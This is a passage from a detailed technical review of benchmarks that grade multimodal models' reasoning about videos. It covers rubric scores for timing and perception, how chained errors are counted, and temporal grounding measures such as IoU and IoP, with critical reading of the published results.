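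These were answers, not chains of thought, and the scale was different, so the comparison with MINERVA is loose. Still, it suggests that MiRA's 0.79 for timing is about as high as we could expect, and that its 0.59 for perception could be higher.

### Is timing still the weakest point?

Nagrani and colleagues also used MiRA, with references, to grade chains from eight models on the full benchmark. Wang, Zhou and colleagues later graded Gemini 2.5 Pro and their own agent, which is built on it. The table shows eight of these ten systems, with the two graded later at the bottom.

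| System | Temporal | Perceptual | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 35.9% |
| InternVideo2.5 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.39 | 0.42 | 35.1% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.57 | 45.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75 | 0.62 | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.60 | 61.8% |
| *Active Video Perception* agent | 0.82 | 0.62 | 65.6% |

Temporal scores vary much more than perceptual scores, and they don't track accuracy closely. The top three open-weight models were about equally accurate, but Qwen2.5-VL scored far higher for timing than the other two. Much of that difference probably comes from how often the models wrote down times. For example, when asked how many shots two goalkeepers had saved, InternVideo2.5 wrote only that counting the shots would give the answer, then chose the right option. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate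 than Gemini 2.0 Flash but scored lower for timing, although different research groups tested them and may have used different prompts.

Timing was the weakest criterion in the human grades, but this isn't clearly true of the better models. The judge gave none of the five closed models that Nagrani and colleagues tested a lower score for timing than for perception. But it also graded perception 0.14 lower than people did, on average. Adding 0.14 to the perception scores would put perception above timing for all five models, though by only 0.01 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge isn't accurate enough to show whether timing or perception is the bigger problem for these models.

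The human-graded sample may also make timing look worse than it was on the full benchmark. The three models in that sample scored 0.39, 0.67 and 0.75 for timing on the full set, so an even mix of their chains should average about 0.60, but the judge gave the sample 0.434. Nagrani and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may have arisen because the sampled chains came from a prompt without an instruction to give times.

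On first-person videos, *Minerva-Ego* found that all four models scored lower on perceptual correctness than on any other criterion. The models' chains mentioned only 20% to 50% of the relevant objects in the reference chains. The models may have seen some of the missing objects without mentioning them, but their accuracy was low too. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, answered 40.1% of the questions correctly with 64 frames and 49.8% with 1,024, compared with 91.8% for people.

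The agent in *Active Video Perception* improves on Gemini 2.5 Pro alone mainly in timing. It plans which part of the video to watch, records what it finds, and looks again if the evidence isn't sufficient. Its temporal score was 0.20 higher and its completeness score rose from 0.78 to 0.93, but its perceptual score was only 0.02 higher. Part of this improvement comes from the format, which requires a start and end time for each piece of evidence. The 3.8-point gain in accuracy suggests that the agent is also better at finding the evidence.

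### Putting the rubric in the prompt

Nagrani and colleagues also tested whether the rubric could help a model answer questions. With 256 frames and a transcript, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 46.47% of the questions right when it answered directly and 51.22% when it reasoned first. When they added the four criteria to the reasoning prompt and told the model its reasoning would be graded on them, accuracy rose to 53.47%.

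The last gain is about 34 more correct answers out of 1,515, so chance could account for some of it. But it takes very little extra compute, because the model still answers in one pass. The average MiRA score across the four criteria rose from 0.65 to 0.75. This is weaker evidence that the reasoning improved, because a model given the criteria can raise its score just by writing more timestamps and steps. For the same reason, MiRA scores are comparable only between models that received the same instructions.

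### Accuracy since 2025

The best model in the original tests was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 66.2% of the questions correctly with 1,024 frames and a transcript. People scored 92.5%. The table adds results from 2026. Those for VLX-VR come from Li and colleagues, and the rest come from ByteDance, which develops the Seed models, in its *Seed2.1* page and an earlier page of results for Seed2.0.

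| System | Accuracy on MINERVA |
|---|---|
| People | 92.5% |
| VLX-VR | 78.8% |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.6% |
| Seed2.0 Lite (April version) | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.5% |

VLX-VR closes nearly half of the gap between the best model of 2025 and people. Differences of a few points lower down the table may not mean much, because the testing conditions varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.2% in one paper and 61.8% in another, which tested it without a transcript and with input limited to 128,000 tokens. The varied conditions may also be why two newer Gemini models appear below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

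VLX-VR still has trouble with some of the same tasks as earlier models. It correctly answered 66.7% of counting questions and 69.2% of questions about changes of state, but 90.8% of those that required reading. Counting was also the weakest skill for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 51.7%, and for people, at 86.1%. Long videos are less difficult for models than they were. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.9% on videos under five minutes to 58.0% on those over 15 minutes, while VLX-VR's rose from 76.7% to 80.9%, though it was 74.7% on videos longer than half an hour.

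Most of these results are for answers only, but Li and colleagues also compared VLX-VR's chains with the references. They report that 96.2% of the chains behind correct answers were consistent with the reference chain, so about 45 correct answers had chains that weren't. They don't say whether people or a model judged consistency, or how strictly. They also trained VLX-VR partly to agree with reference chains, so high agreement is expected, and they caution that agreement doesn't show that the chain reflects how the model reached its answer.

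## How are errors counted when one step depends on another?

A step in a chain of thought can be wrong only because an earlier step was. A grader that marks both steps wrong counts one mistake twice, while a grader that stops at the first mistake doesn't check the rest of the chain.

Suppose a model watches a recording of a football match and has to say how many shots the injured player's substitute took before half-time. The answer depends on five pieces of evidence:

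| | Evidence | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Number 9 gets injured at 12:40 | Nothing else |
| B | Number 14 replaces number 9 | A |
| C | Number 14 shoots at 21:05, 30:10 and 52:40 | B |
| D | Half-time begins at 46:00 | Nothing else |
| E | Number 14 took two shots before half-time | C and D |

The model mistakes a trip at 5:15 for the injury, follows the wrong substitute, and takes a drinks break for half-time. All five of its steps are wrong, but steps B, C and E may be wrong only because A and D were. Counting every wrong step gives five errors. Stopping at the first error gives one and leaves out the separate mistake about half-time. Neither count shows whether the model would have found all of number 14's shots if it had followed the right player.

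The choice also affects which kinds of error look common. Chains tend to start with perception and end with reasoning, so a grader who stops at the first error will miss many reasoning errors. A grader who counts every wrong step will count conclusions that follow correctly from a misread scene as reasoning errors.

### Counting every wrong step

VCR-Bench counts every wrong step. In the explosion example, GPT-4o rejected both the extra explosion and the total of three, even though o1 had added up its own list correctly.

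*ViRectify* (Hei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also marks inherited errors as wrong, but records where each one came from. The dataset contains over 30,000 faulty reasoning chains about videos. Small open-weight models wrote most of them, and GPT-4o made the rest by inserting errors into correct solutions. OpenAI's o4-mini then labelled each step using written captions of the video and listed the source of each error. In one chain about how many animals appear in a video, step 7 states that there are no animals besides a horse, although a dog is visible from 0:43 to 0:47. Step 8 then concludes that there is one animal. Both steps count as wrong, but step 7 is listed as the source of the error in step 8, so there is only one original error.

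The faulty chains contain 4.78 wrong steps on average, which overstates the number of separate mistakes. For the inserted errors, GPT-4o was prompted to let the first error influence at least two later steps, so those chains should have at least three wrong steps. The links between errors seem useful for training. When Hei and colleagues trained a model to predict the links as well as the labels, it labelled 82.4% of steps correctly, compared with 72.2% when they removed the reward for correct links.

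*Recalling the Past to Answer the Present* measures how errors spread between five stages: locating the evidence, citing it accurately, giving each piece its proper role, completing the chain, and deriving the answer. One metric records the first stage a response fails. Another, the error propagation rate, is the share of failed stages that immediately follow another failed stage.

This rate can miss inherited errors. Suppose a question needs three pieces of evidence, and a model misses one but uses the other two correctly. The model fails the first stage. It passes the second and third, which cover only the evidence it found, but fails the fourth, which requires at least 80% of the evidence. If its answer follows from the evidence it found, it passes the fifth. The two failed stages aren't adjacent, so the propagation rate is 0, even though the missing evidence caused both failures.

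### Correcting an error and trying again

In *MINERVA-Cultural*, researchers from Google DeepMind and UC Berkeley correct a model's first mistakes, then rerun it to see what else goes wrong. The benchmark has 2,400 questions about 540 videos from 18 locales, each a region and one of its languages, such as Tamil in India. Local experts wrote the questions, answers and reference chains in those languages. People scored 95.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 45.1% and GPT-5 42.2%.

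The researchers call their method iterative error isolation. It has five steps:

1. A language model converts the human reference chain into an evidence graph. Each node is one piece of evidence: an observation from one moment in the video, an outside fact, or an inference from earlier evidence. An arrow connects two nodes if getting the first wrong would prevent a model from reaching the second.
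2. The model being tested receives the video and the question, and writes its reasoning and an answer.
3. A grader starts with the nodes that depend on nothing else and checks whether the model found that evidence. If it did, the grader moves on to the nodes that depend on it. If it didn't, the grader tags the cause and leaves the later nodes on that path unjudged.
4. The model tries again with a hint, which contains the evidence it missed and the evidence it had already found.
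5. The grader removes the nodes it has judged and repeats the process with the rest of the graph.

In the football example, the grader would tag A and D as errors in the first round and leave the other three nodes unjudged. Given the correct times for the injury and half-time, the model might then identify number 14 but miss the shot at 30:10, which would be a new error at C. Given all three shots, it could conclude that two came before half-time. The total would be three errors.

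One of the British questions required a model to spot a book with a ripped corner, identify its author and know which college he had attended. Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 picked the wrong book. When the hint gave them the right one, both identified the author but not his college, which the video didn't mention. Without the later rounds, a grader would have recorded the failure of perception but missed the gap in knowledge.

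According to the main text, a hint corrects all the failed nodes, but the published prompt tells the grader to correct only the first. If the researchers used the prompt as printed, the hint in the football example would give the model the time of the injury but not the start of half-time. The grader would still remove D, and could later count the wrong total at E as a new error. Some inherited errors may therefore remain in the results.

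### What the corrections revealed

The researchers applied this method to 878 questions across six locales. The graphs contain an average of 5.0 pieces of evidence per question, and over 63% of the evidence comes from a specific time in the video. The graphs average only 2.5 levels deep, so many pieces of evidence don't depend on each other. The analysis covers only answers that an automatic judge had scored as completely wrong, 490 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 524 from GPT-5.

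The table shows the number of errors per 100 questions. The 100 includes questions that the model got right, and one wrong answer can involve several errors.

| Error type | What went wrong | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal localization | The model searched the wrong part of the video | 30.0 | 47.5 |
| Spatial grounding | It looked at the right moment but missed the object or event | 37.5 | 31.1 |
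| Attribute misidentification | It found the object but got a property wrong, such as its colour | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| Spurious object or event | It invented something or counted too many | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Reasoning | It planned badly or drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Knowledge | It lacked an outside fact or got one wrong | 5.5 | 6.8 |

The researchers group the first four types as "cultural visual perception" and attribute about 75% of all failures to them. This definition of perception is broad because it includes searching the wrong part of the video, which the original MINERVA rubric grades separately. Without these temporal localization errors, the share falls to about 48% for Gemini and 35% for GPT-5. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the errors may reflect general weaknesses in perception and have little to do with culture.

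In the reported results, Gemini made about 7% fewer perception errors than GPT-5, but it also had about 6% fewer failed answers, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. Per failed answer, both models made about 1.5 perception errors and about 2.1 errors in total. They differed more in the type of perception error. GPT-5 more often searched the wrong part of the video, while Gemini more often looked at the right moment and missed what was there.

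About 22% of Gemini's errors appeared only after the first round. These included 78 reasoning errors, or roughly a third of all its reasoning errors, going by the rates in the table. So stopping at the first error misses reasoning errors in particular, but it would have changed the overall mix of errors only slightly, because reasoning made up about 18% of Gemini's errors in the first round and 22% over all rounds.

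The models solved 99.7% of the questions within five rounds. But the last node of each graph contains the answer, and a model that fails there gets the answer as a hint, so the result isn't evidence that the models reason well once they have the facts.

### How reliable are the tags?

Gemini 2.5 Pro tagged the errors and wrote the hints, and it was also one of the two models tested. To make the tags more reliable, the researchers gave it detailed definitions and examples, asked for each classification three times and took the majority vote. They also checked the tags for 60 questions by hand and agreed with 88.5% of those tags.

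Repeated votes by the same model can't remove a consistent bias. The manual check can't rule one out either, because the researchers report a single agreement figure rather than one for each model. The two models had equal error counts per failed answer, which is mildly reassuring, since a grader that favoured its own chains would probably have found fewer errors in them.

The split between error types is less certain. In Russian, Gemini made 42.7 reasoning errors per 100 questions and GPT-5 made 23.0, but in Tamil, Gemini made 15.2 and GPT-5 made 41.6. The models may differ this much between languages, or the grader may apply the tags differently in each language. The "reasoning" tag also covers more than faulty logic. For one Mexican question, GPT-5 concluded immediately that it didn't have the answer, and the grader tagged this as a reasoning error because the model hadn't planned a search.

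Some temporal errors may come from missing frames rather than a poor search, and the tags don't distinguish the two. Both models received 256 frames, which would be 14 seconds apart in an hour-long video if evenly spaced. An event could then be up to seven seconds from the nearest frame, but the grader allows only five seconds of error when the time of an event is critical.

Because the analysis covers only wrong answers, it can't show how often a model reaches the right answer through false steps. The researchers don't address this limitation. Correct answers would also be a useful control, since we don't know how many errors the same grader would find in them.

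The method also can't grade a valid route that the human annotator didn't take. If the reference chain uses a landmark to identify a city and the model uses a signboard, the grader marks a "divergence" and stops judging that path. The researchers say this happened in only 2% of questions, because most questions depend on specific visual evidence. But they excluded correct answers, where valid alternative routes should be more common, so 2% is probably an underestimate for the whole benchmark.

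### Fixing the chain in advance

Another solution is to control the steps from the start, so that a model can't build on its own mistakes. Causal questions suit this approach because each event leads to the next. Several benchmarks, including *CaST-Bench* (2026), use such questions, but *CausalStep* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also controls the order in which a model sees the events.

One test uses 100 videos, each divided into 8.76 segments on average. A model first answers a descriptive question about the opening segment. If it answers correctly, it moves on to the next segment and answers a question about how the previous events led to this one. It sees only the current and previous segments, along with its previous correct answer. A wrong answer breaks the chain, and the model has to start a new one with a descriptive question. All the questions are multiple choice, with eight options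 on average.

The table shows results for people and four of the 16 models, all from 2024 or 2025. The last column covers causal questions that the model answered using only the current segment.

| | Videos completed without an error | Restarts per video | Descriptive questions | Causal questions, one segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79% | 0.74 | 92.0% | 76.8% |
| o4-mini | 51% | 1.69 | 85.2% | 39.8% |
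| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% | 1.68 | 84.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29% | 2.42 | 77.7% | 26.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 7% | 3.14 | 67.1% | 15.2% |

Li and colleagues interpret the low scores in the last column as a critical weakness in causal reasoning. However, o4-mini must have done far better than 39.8% on causal questions within a chain. To complete an average video 51% of the time, it would need to get about 93% of the questions right, assuming equal difficulty. This estimate is rough because the videos have between 2 and 51 segments, but it suggests that much of the difficulty in the last column comes from withholding the segment that shows the cause. People coped much better than the models when that segment was withheld, so there is still a real gap.

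The protocol stops errors from spreading, but its scores depend heavily on where an error happens. The first causal question in a chain is worth one point, the second two, and so on, while descriptive questions are always worth one. A perfect run through nine segments earns 37 points. A single mistake in the last segment reduces this to 30, and one in the fifth reduces it to 18. These figures follow the rules in the text, but the published pseudocode restarts the chain one segment later and gives two points for the first causal question.

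Some of the published chain lengths can't be right. For three of the weakest models, the reported average length of each video's longest chain is greater than the reported maximum across all videos. LLaVA-OneVision, for example, has an average of 5.20 and a maximum of 4.

In *MM-CoT* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues write the reasoning chains themselves, so they don't need to trace errors. A model sees an image or a video and chooses the one sound chain of three events from several options. Each wrong chain either contradicts what is shown or has faulty logic, but not both. For instance, if an elbow knocks a cup off a table and the cup breaks, one wrong chain might replace the elbow with a cat, and another might have the cup fall because it broke. *MMErroR* (2026) similarly gives the model chains about single images, each containing exactly one error to classify.

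On the 2,100 video questions in *MM-CoT*, people scored 82.6%, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 32.0%, Claude Sonnet 4 25.4%, GPT-5 19.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.7%. Each question has one correct chain and four wrong ones, so guessing should give 20%. GPT-5 and Gemini scored close to that, but other results were far below it. Five models, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0% on the hardest questions. Without the video, the four models tested scored between 0.2% and 2.4%, and people scored 4.4%. Either the scoring was stricter than described, or many responses didn't count as valid choices. The gap between people and models is large enough to be informative, but we can't tell from these scores which models did better than guessing.

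Even with clear scoring, choosing a sound chain of reasoning is a different task from writing one. A model might reject a chain that includes an invented cat and still invent a cat in its own reasoning. The fixed options also don't show which errors a model would make by itself. The evidence graphs in *MINERVA-Cultural* can show those errors, although with less certainty about each tag.

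## How can each step be checked against a moment in the video?

*MINERVA-Cultural* uses a language model to check whether each piece of evidence comes from the right part of the video. This check needs only simple arithmetic if the annotators and the tested model both give start and end times. But tests differ in what a model must locate, and most don't require a time for every step.

For the earlier question of what a cook adds right after the onions, the simplest test names the event ("When does the cook add garlic?") and requires only its time, as in VCR-Bench's temporal grounding task. A harder test requires the answer and one interval that supports it, such as "garlic, 3:00 to 3:12". The most demanding test would require an interval for every perception step: the onions go in at 3:00, the garlic goes in at 3:10, and nothing else goes in between.

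If a model's reasoning is wrong and it cites only 3:00 to 3:12 for its whole answer, a grader can't tell whether the model saw the onions, the garlic or both. If the model cites an interval for each step, the grader can check the steps separately. Conclusions don't need their own intervals because they depend on earlier steps.

### Two measures of overlap

Temporal IoU (intersection over union) is the time that the predicted and true intervals share, divided by the time that at least one of them covers. Intersection over prediction (IoP) divides the shared time by the length of the prediction. *DiffGround* (2026) notes that this makes IoP similar to precision. The table shows both scores for five predictions about a 100-second video in which the true interval is 40 to 50 seconds.

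| Prediction | Shared time | IoU | IoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 to 46 s | 4 s | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 38 to 52 s | 10 s | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 40 to 70 s | 10 s | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 45.0 to 45.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0 to 100 s | 10 s | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first prediction fails an IoU threshold of 0.7, although it lies wholly inside the evidence. The fourth shows that a model that knows roughly when something happened, but not when it started or ended, can exploit IoP and get a perfect score by citing a fraction of a second near the middle. A tiny interval chosen at random from this video would pass any IoP threshold about 10% of the time, whereas citing the whole video would fail a threshold of 0.5.

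Whether one model looks better than another can depend on the choice of measure. Chen, Xiao and Yang (2026), in *Long-to-Short Video Evidence Reasoning for Grounded Question Answering*, trained a model called LOVER from an earlier one, Time-R1. They tested both on ReXTime, whose questions connect events in different parts of a video. If a right answer counts only when its interval has an IoU of at least 0.5, LOVER scores 21.9% and Time-R1 21.5%. With the same threshold for IoP, they score 43.1% and 38.0%. LOVER's training rewarded a high IoP, so a bigger lead on that measure is expected. Its average IoU also rose slightly, so it didn't just learn to cite tiny intervals.

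Chen and colleagues prefer IoP because a few frames are often enough to answer a question and because annotated boundaries are imprecise. That makes sense when a step is finding something to look at, but less sense when it describes a whole event, since IoP ignores how much of the event the model left out.

### V-STaR's chained questions

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *V-STaR*, ask models what happened, when it happened and where in the picture it happened. The benchmark, first released in 2025, has 2,094 videos with an average length of 110 seconds, and the events to locate last nine seconds on average. One chain of questions about a television scene runs as follows:

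1. What does Leonard look at when he talks to his friends? (His laptop.)
2. When does Leonard look at his laptop while talking to his friends? (0 to 7.83 seconds.)
3. Where is the laptop during that time? (A box around it in each annotated frame.)

In a second chain, the "where" question comes before the "when" question, which includes the boxes without their times. Each question includes the correct answers to the earlier ones, so a mistake doesn't carry over. But this means the "when" question always names the event. V-STaR therefore tests whether a model can locate a named event, and doesn't check the times in the model's own chain of thought.

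The three scores are the accuracy of the "what" answers, the average temporal IoU, and the average overlap of the boxes, calculated in the same way from areas. Cheng and colleagues wanted one combined score. An ordinary average can hide a very low score, and a geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together) is zero whenever one of them is zero. They instead subtract each score from 1, take the geometric mean of the results, and use its negative logarithm, multiplied by 100:

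LGM = −(100/3) × [ln(1 − what) + ln(1 − when) + ln(1 − where)]

The full formula adds a tiny constant inside each logarithm so that a perfect score doesn't produce ln(0). In the first chain, GPT-4o scored 0.6078 for "what", 0.1667 for "when" and 0.0647 for "where". The three negative logarithms are 0.936, 0.182 and 0.067, which add up to 1.185. The LGM is therefore 39.5, and about 79% of it comes from the "what" question.

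This formula rewards models with uneven scores, whereas a geometric mean penalizes them. A model with 30% on all three questions gets an LGM of 35.7, while a model with 90%, 0% and 0% gets 76.8. The same effect appears in the published results. Video-CCAM scored 59.4% for "what" and 1.5% for "when", and produced no usable boxes. Its LGM is 30.5, higher than the 27.1 of Video-LLaMA3, which scored 41.9%, 23.0% and 0.9% on the three questions and has the higher ordinary average. The separate scores are therefore more informative than the LGM, which matters because later work such as *SER* (2026) uses V-STaR as its main test of evidence grounding.

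GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the "what" questions correctly. On 15.1% of the questions, it both answered correctly and located the event with a temporal IoU of at least 0.3. On only 4.5%, it also had a box overlap of at least 0.1, even though both thresholds are lenient. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 53.0%, 19.7% and 3.5%.

The order of the questions also affects the scores. The box overlap of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 13.6% when the question gave the time to 2.0% when it didn't. Cheng and colleagues take such drops as a sign that models have knowledge they can't use in explicit reasoning. A simpler explanation is that a question without the time is harder, because the model has to find the right moment before it can draw a box.

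### Evidence as a list of described intervals

*EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to checking individual steps. It requires a model to write a list of evidence, then its reasoning, then an answer in its own words. Each piece of evidence is a time interval in the video with a short description, so it is a perception step that has a time attached. *EG-VQA* doesn't score the reasoning that follows.

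The test set has 2,889 questions about 336 videos, with an average of 2.36 pieces of evidence per question. Videos in the full dataset average about three minutes. GPT-4o wrote the questions, answers and evidence from timed captions that people had corrected. Two other models then checked the results, and people settled the models' disagreements.

The main metric, EG-F1, counts a predicted piece of evidence as a match only if its interval overlaps a reference interval enough and its description is similar enough to the reference description. A small language model measures the similarity. A program then pairs predicted and reference evidence one to one. If the reference has two pieces of evidence and the model gives three, of which one matches, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40. Huang and colleagues average the result over three combinations of overlap and similarity thresholds.

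They also report a grounded answer score, which multiplies each answer's mark (0, 0.5 or 1) by a version of EG-F1 that gives partial credit, so a wrong answer scores 0 however good its evidence is. In the table, the answer score gives half credit for partly correct answers, and interval F1 ignores the descriptions.

| | Answer score | Interval F1 | EG-F1 | Grounded answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
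| People | 71.0 | 73.8 | 56.3 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.0 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 45.2 | 15.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| EG-Reasoner | 42.7 | 37.9 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.2 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 40.6 | 20.7 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.0 | 13.9 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-4o answered about equally well, but GPT-5.6 Luna's evidence scored about three times as high. Dividing the grounded answer score by the answer score gives the average quality of the evidence behind the credited answers. This average is 0.15 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.05 for GPT-4o and 0.48 for people.

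Some of the gap between models and people may come from wording. With the IoU threshold fixed at 0.3, raising the similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cut people's EG-F1 from 84.6 to 47.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 25.6 to 4.1. The reference descriptions are short captions such as "Roll the lemons", so a model can describe the right event accurately in a fuller sentence and still miss the stricter threshold. EG-Reasoner could have learned this style, since Huang and colleagues trained it on other questions from the same dataset, but wording can't explain its lead in interval F1.

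### Evidence as intervals and outlined objects

In *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduce ST-Evidence, a benchmark in which models must mark the objects that support an answer as well as the time intervals. To explain why a man fell, for instance, a model should mark both the man and the ladder that slipped, from 8.6 to 11 seconds. People marked the intervals for the benchmark. They also outlined the objects at six frames per second or reused existing human outlines, and other researchers reviewed the work.

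The main version has 2,706 multiple-choice questions about 2,548 short videos. General models can't draw outlines that follow an object through a video, so they describe the objects in words and a separate model, UniPixel-3B, draws the outlines. The outline score averages how closely each outline's area and edge match the annotation. The table lists general models first, then models built to outline objects.

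| Model | Answer accuracy | Temporal IoU | IoP | Outline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 42.8 | 57.1 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 83.6% | 38.4 | 50.6 | 41.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 82.6% | 30.6 | 41.6 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9% | 33.0 | 44.3 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.2% | 20.5 | 30.1 | 39.5 |
| Sa2VA | 76.8% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| UniPixel-7B | 75.0% | 1.4 | 2.4 | 40.3 |
| UniPixel-7B, trained on evidence | 76.0% | 21.1 | 37.1 | 54.1 |

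Wang and colleagues conclude that outline scores are low mainly because models fail to identify the right objects. In their check on 100 questions, UniPixel-3B, which draws the outlines, scored 44.7 when people described the objects and 25.6 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Better descriptions help, but even with human descriptions the drawing model itself loses more than half of the available marks. The outline scores of general models are therefore a poor measure of whether those models identified the right objects.

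A second version offers four candidate intervals and four candidate outlines, so models don't have to draw. Guessing would be right 25% of the time for each. OpenAI o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both answered about 81% of the questions correctly, but o3 chose the right interval 50.7% of the time and the right outline 84.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right interval 78.8% of the time and the right outline 36.3%.

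### General and specialised models

Models built to locate things have mostly done well only at the kind of locating they were trained for. On V-STaR, Sa2VA had the best box overlap (32.3%, against 13.6% for the next model), but its temporal IoU was 0.1% and it answered only 16.4% of the "what" questions correctly. Three models designed to handle time, TimeChat, VTimeLLM and TRACE, had temporal IoUs of 12.0% to 19.7%, below Gemini 2.0 Flash's 24.5%.

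Training UniPixel-7B on 160,000 examples of answers with evidence gave it the best outline score on ST-Evidence. Its temporal IoU also rose from almost zero to 21.1, but that is still half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. EG-Reasoner gives stronger support for specialised training, because its 7B model found more of the correct intervals than GPT-5.6 Luna.

Among general models, newer versions have brought more improvement than larger sizes. Qwen3-VL-4B beat the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B on every measure in the table, with a temporal IoU of 33.0 against 20.5. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen3-VL receives a written timestamp alongside the frames, which makes it easier to match what the frames show to a time.

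### Right answers with wrong evidence

NExT-GQA, a 2024 benchmark of videos averaging about 40 seconds, gives the most direct count of right answers with wrong evidence. Under its usual rule, which *TOGA* (2025) sets out, a response counts only if the model picks the right one of five options and cites an interval with an IoP above 0.5. The table uses Huang and colleagues' results for five 7-billion-parameter models.

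| Model | Right answer | Right answer and right interval | Share of right answers with a wrong interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat-R1.5 | 77.9% | 9.1% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72.7% | 11.1% | 85% |
| Time-R1 | 78.4% | 19.4% | 75% |
| VideoChat-R1 | 75.6% | 20.7% | 73% |
| EG-Reasoner | 78.7% | 23.3% | 70% |

These shares depend on the test setup. Chen and colleagues found that Time-R1 gave both a right answer and a right interval 26.1% of the time. GPT-4o, a larger model, had the same problem on ReXTime. It answered 73.7% of the questions correctly, but gave both a right answer and an interval with an IoU of at least 0.5 on only 28.7% of them, so about 61% of its right answers had a wrong interval.

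If a model took its answer from the interval it cites, it should be right much less often when the interval is wrong. By Chen and colleagues' figures, Time-R1's accuracy on NExT-GQA questions with short evidence was about 81% when its interval was right and 76% when the interval was wrong. On the corresponding ReXTime questions, the figures were 71% and 58%. Even these gaps could arise partly because some questions are easier both to answer and to locate in the video.

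The interval a method cites may not depend on the question. *What You Ask is What You Ground* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the intervals that two earlier methods gave for different questions about the same NExT-GQA video. Each method gave almost the same interval whatever the question, with an average IoU of 86% for one and 89% for the other, compared with 21% for the annotated intervals. The paper's new method reduced the average to 28%, but the correlation between its overlaps and the annotated overlaps was only 0.12, so its intervals varied between questions without closely following the annotated pattern.

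### Steps that are hard to check

Many events have no exact start or end. On EG-VQA, people's interval F1 fell from 93.3 at an IoU threshold of 0.1 to 68.8 at 0.5 and 43.5 at 0.7. The people tested mostly agreed with the annotators on which events mattered, but not on their boundaries. The same timing error lowers IoU more for short events. If a prediction has the right length but starts one second late, its IoU is 0.94 for a 30-second event and 0.50 for a three-second one. An IoP threshold of 0.5 or an IoU threshold of 0.3 allows for this kind of disagreement, while an IoU threshold of 0.7 mostly tests whether a model places boundaries where the annotators do.

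Steps that say something doesn't happen are hard to check with any of the measures. Suppose a woman leaves a room at 2:00 in a 10-minute video, and a model writes "she never returns". The evidence is the remaining eight minutes. IoP gives a full score for citing one second of an empty room at 5:00, which proves almost nothing. IoU works better because it requires the model to cite most of the eight minutes, but a model can write "2:00 to 10:00" without having looked at them. EG-F1 is unlikely to help, since its references come from captions of things that happen. ST-Evidence leaves out questions whose evidence spans the entire video, which removes many such steps. The best check is to search for a counterexample, because one clear shot of the woman coming back would refute the step.

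Some steps need evidence from several intervals. Suppose a player shoots from 0:20 to 0:25 and again from 1:20 to 1:25, and the step is "he shoots twice". A model that cites only the first shot gets an IoP of 1.0, because IoP does not penalise the missing half of the evidence. Its IoU, calculated on the total time covered, is 0.50. A model that cites everything from 0:20 to 1:25 includes both shots but has an IoU of only 0.15. Matching the intervals one to one, as EG-F1 does, works well here. The first model gets an F1 of 0.67, and only a model that cites both shots separately gets 1.0. But one-to-one matching penalises a model that divides an event differently. If the reference is 0 to 30 seconds and the model cites 0 to 15 and 15 to 30, only one of the two intervals can match, so F1 is at most 0.67 even though the model covered exactly the right time and would get an IoU of 1.0.

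A model can also choose its answer first and then look for a suitable timestamp. None of the overlap measures can detect this, because they give an interval the same score however the model arrived at it. V-STaR even requires this order, because it gives the model the correct answer before asking "when". EG-VQA asks for the evidence first, but a model could still choose its answer before writing the evidence. The grounded answer score and the NExT-GQA rule check only that good evidence and a right answer appear together.

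Testing whether a model relied on the moment it cites requires changing the video. Wang and colleagues did this on 200 questions to test their annotations. When they pixelated the objects that people had marked as evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 61.1%. When they pixelated other regions instead, it fell to 76.4%. The marked objects mattered, but the model still answered most questions correctly when they were pixelated. To test a model's own timestamps, researchers could hide the interval it cited and see whether its answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably hadn't relied on that interval, unless another part of the video showed the same thing.

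## Do models fail at finding the evidence or at combining it?

A model watching a cooking video might have to decide whether a knife is safe to use on salad. The cook cuts raw chicken with the knife at 2:00 and washes the knife at 9:00. A model that answers "no" because it missed the washing has failed to find the evidence, while one that reports both events but puts the washing first has failed to combine them.

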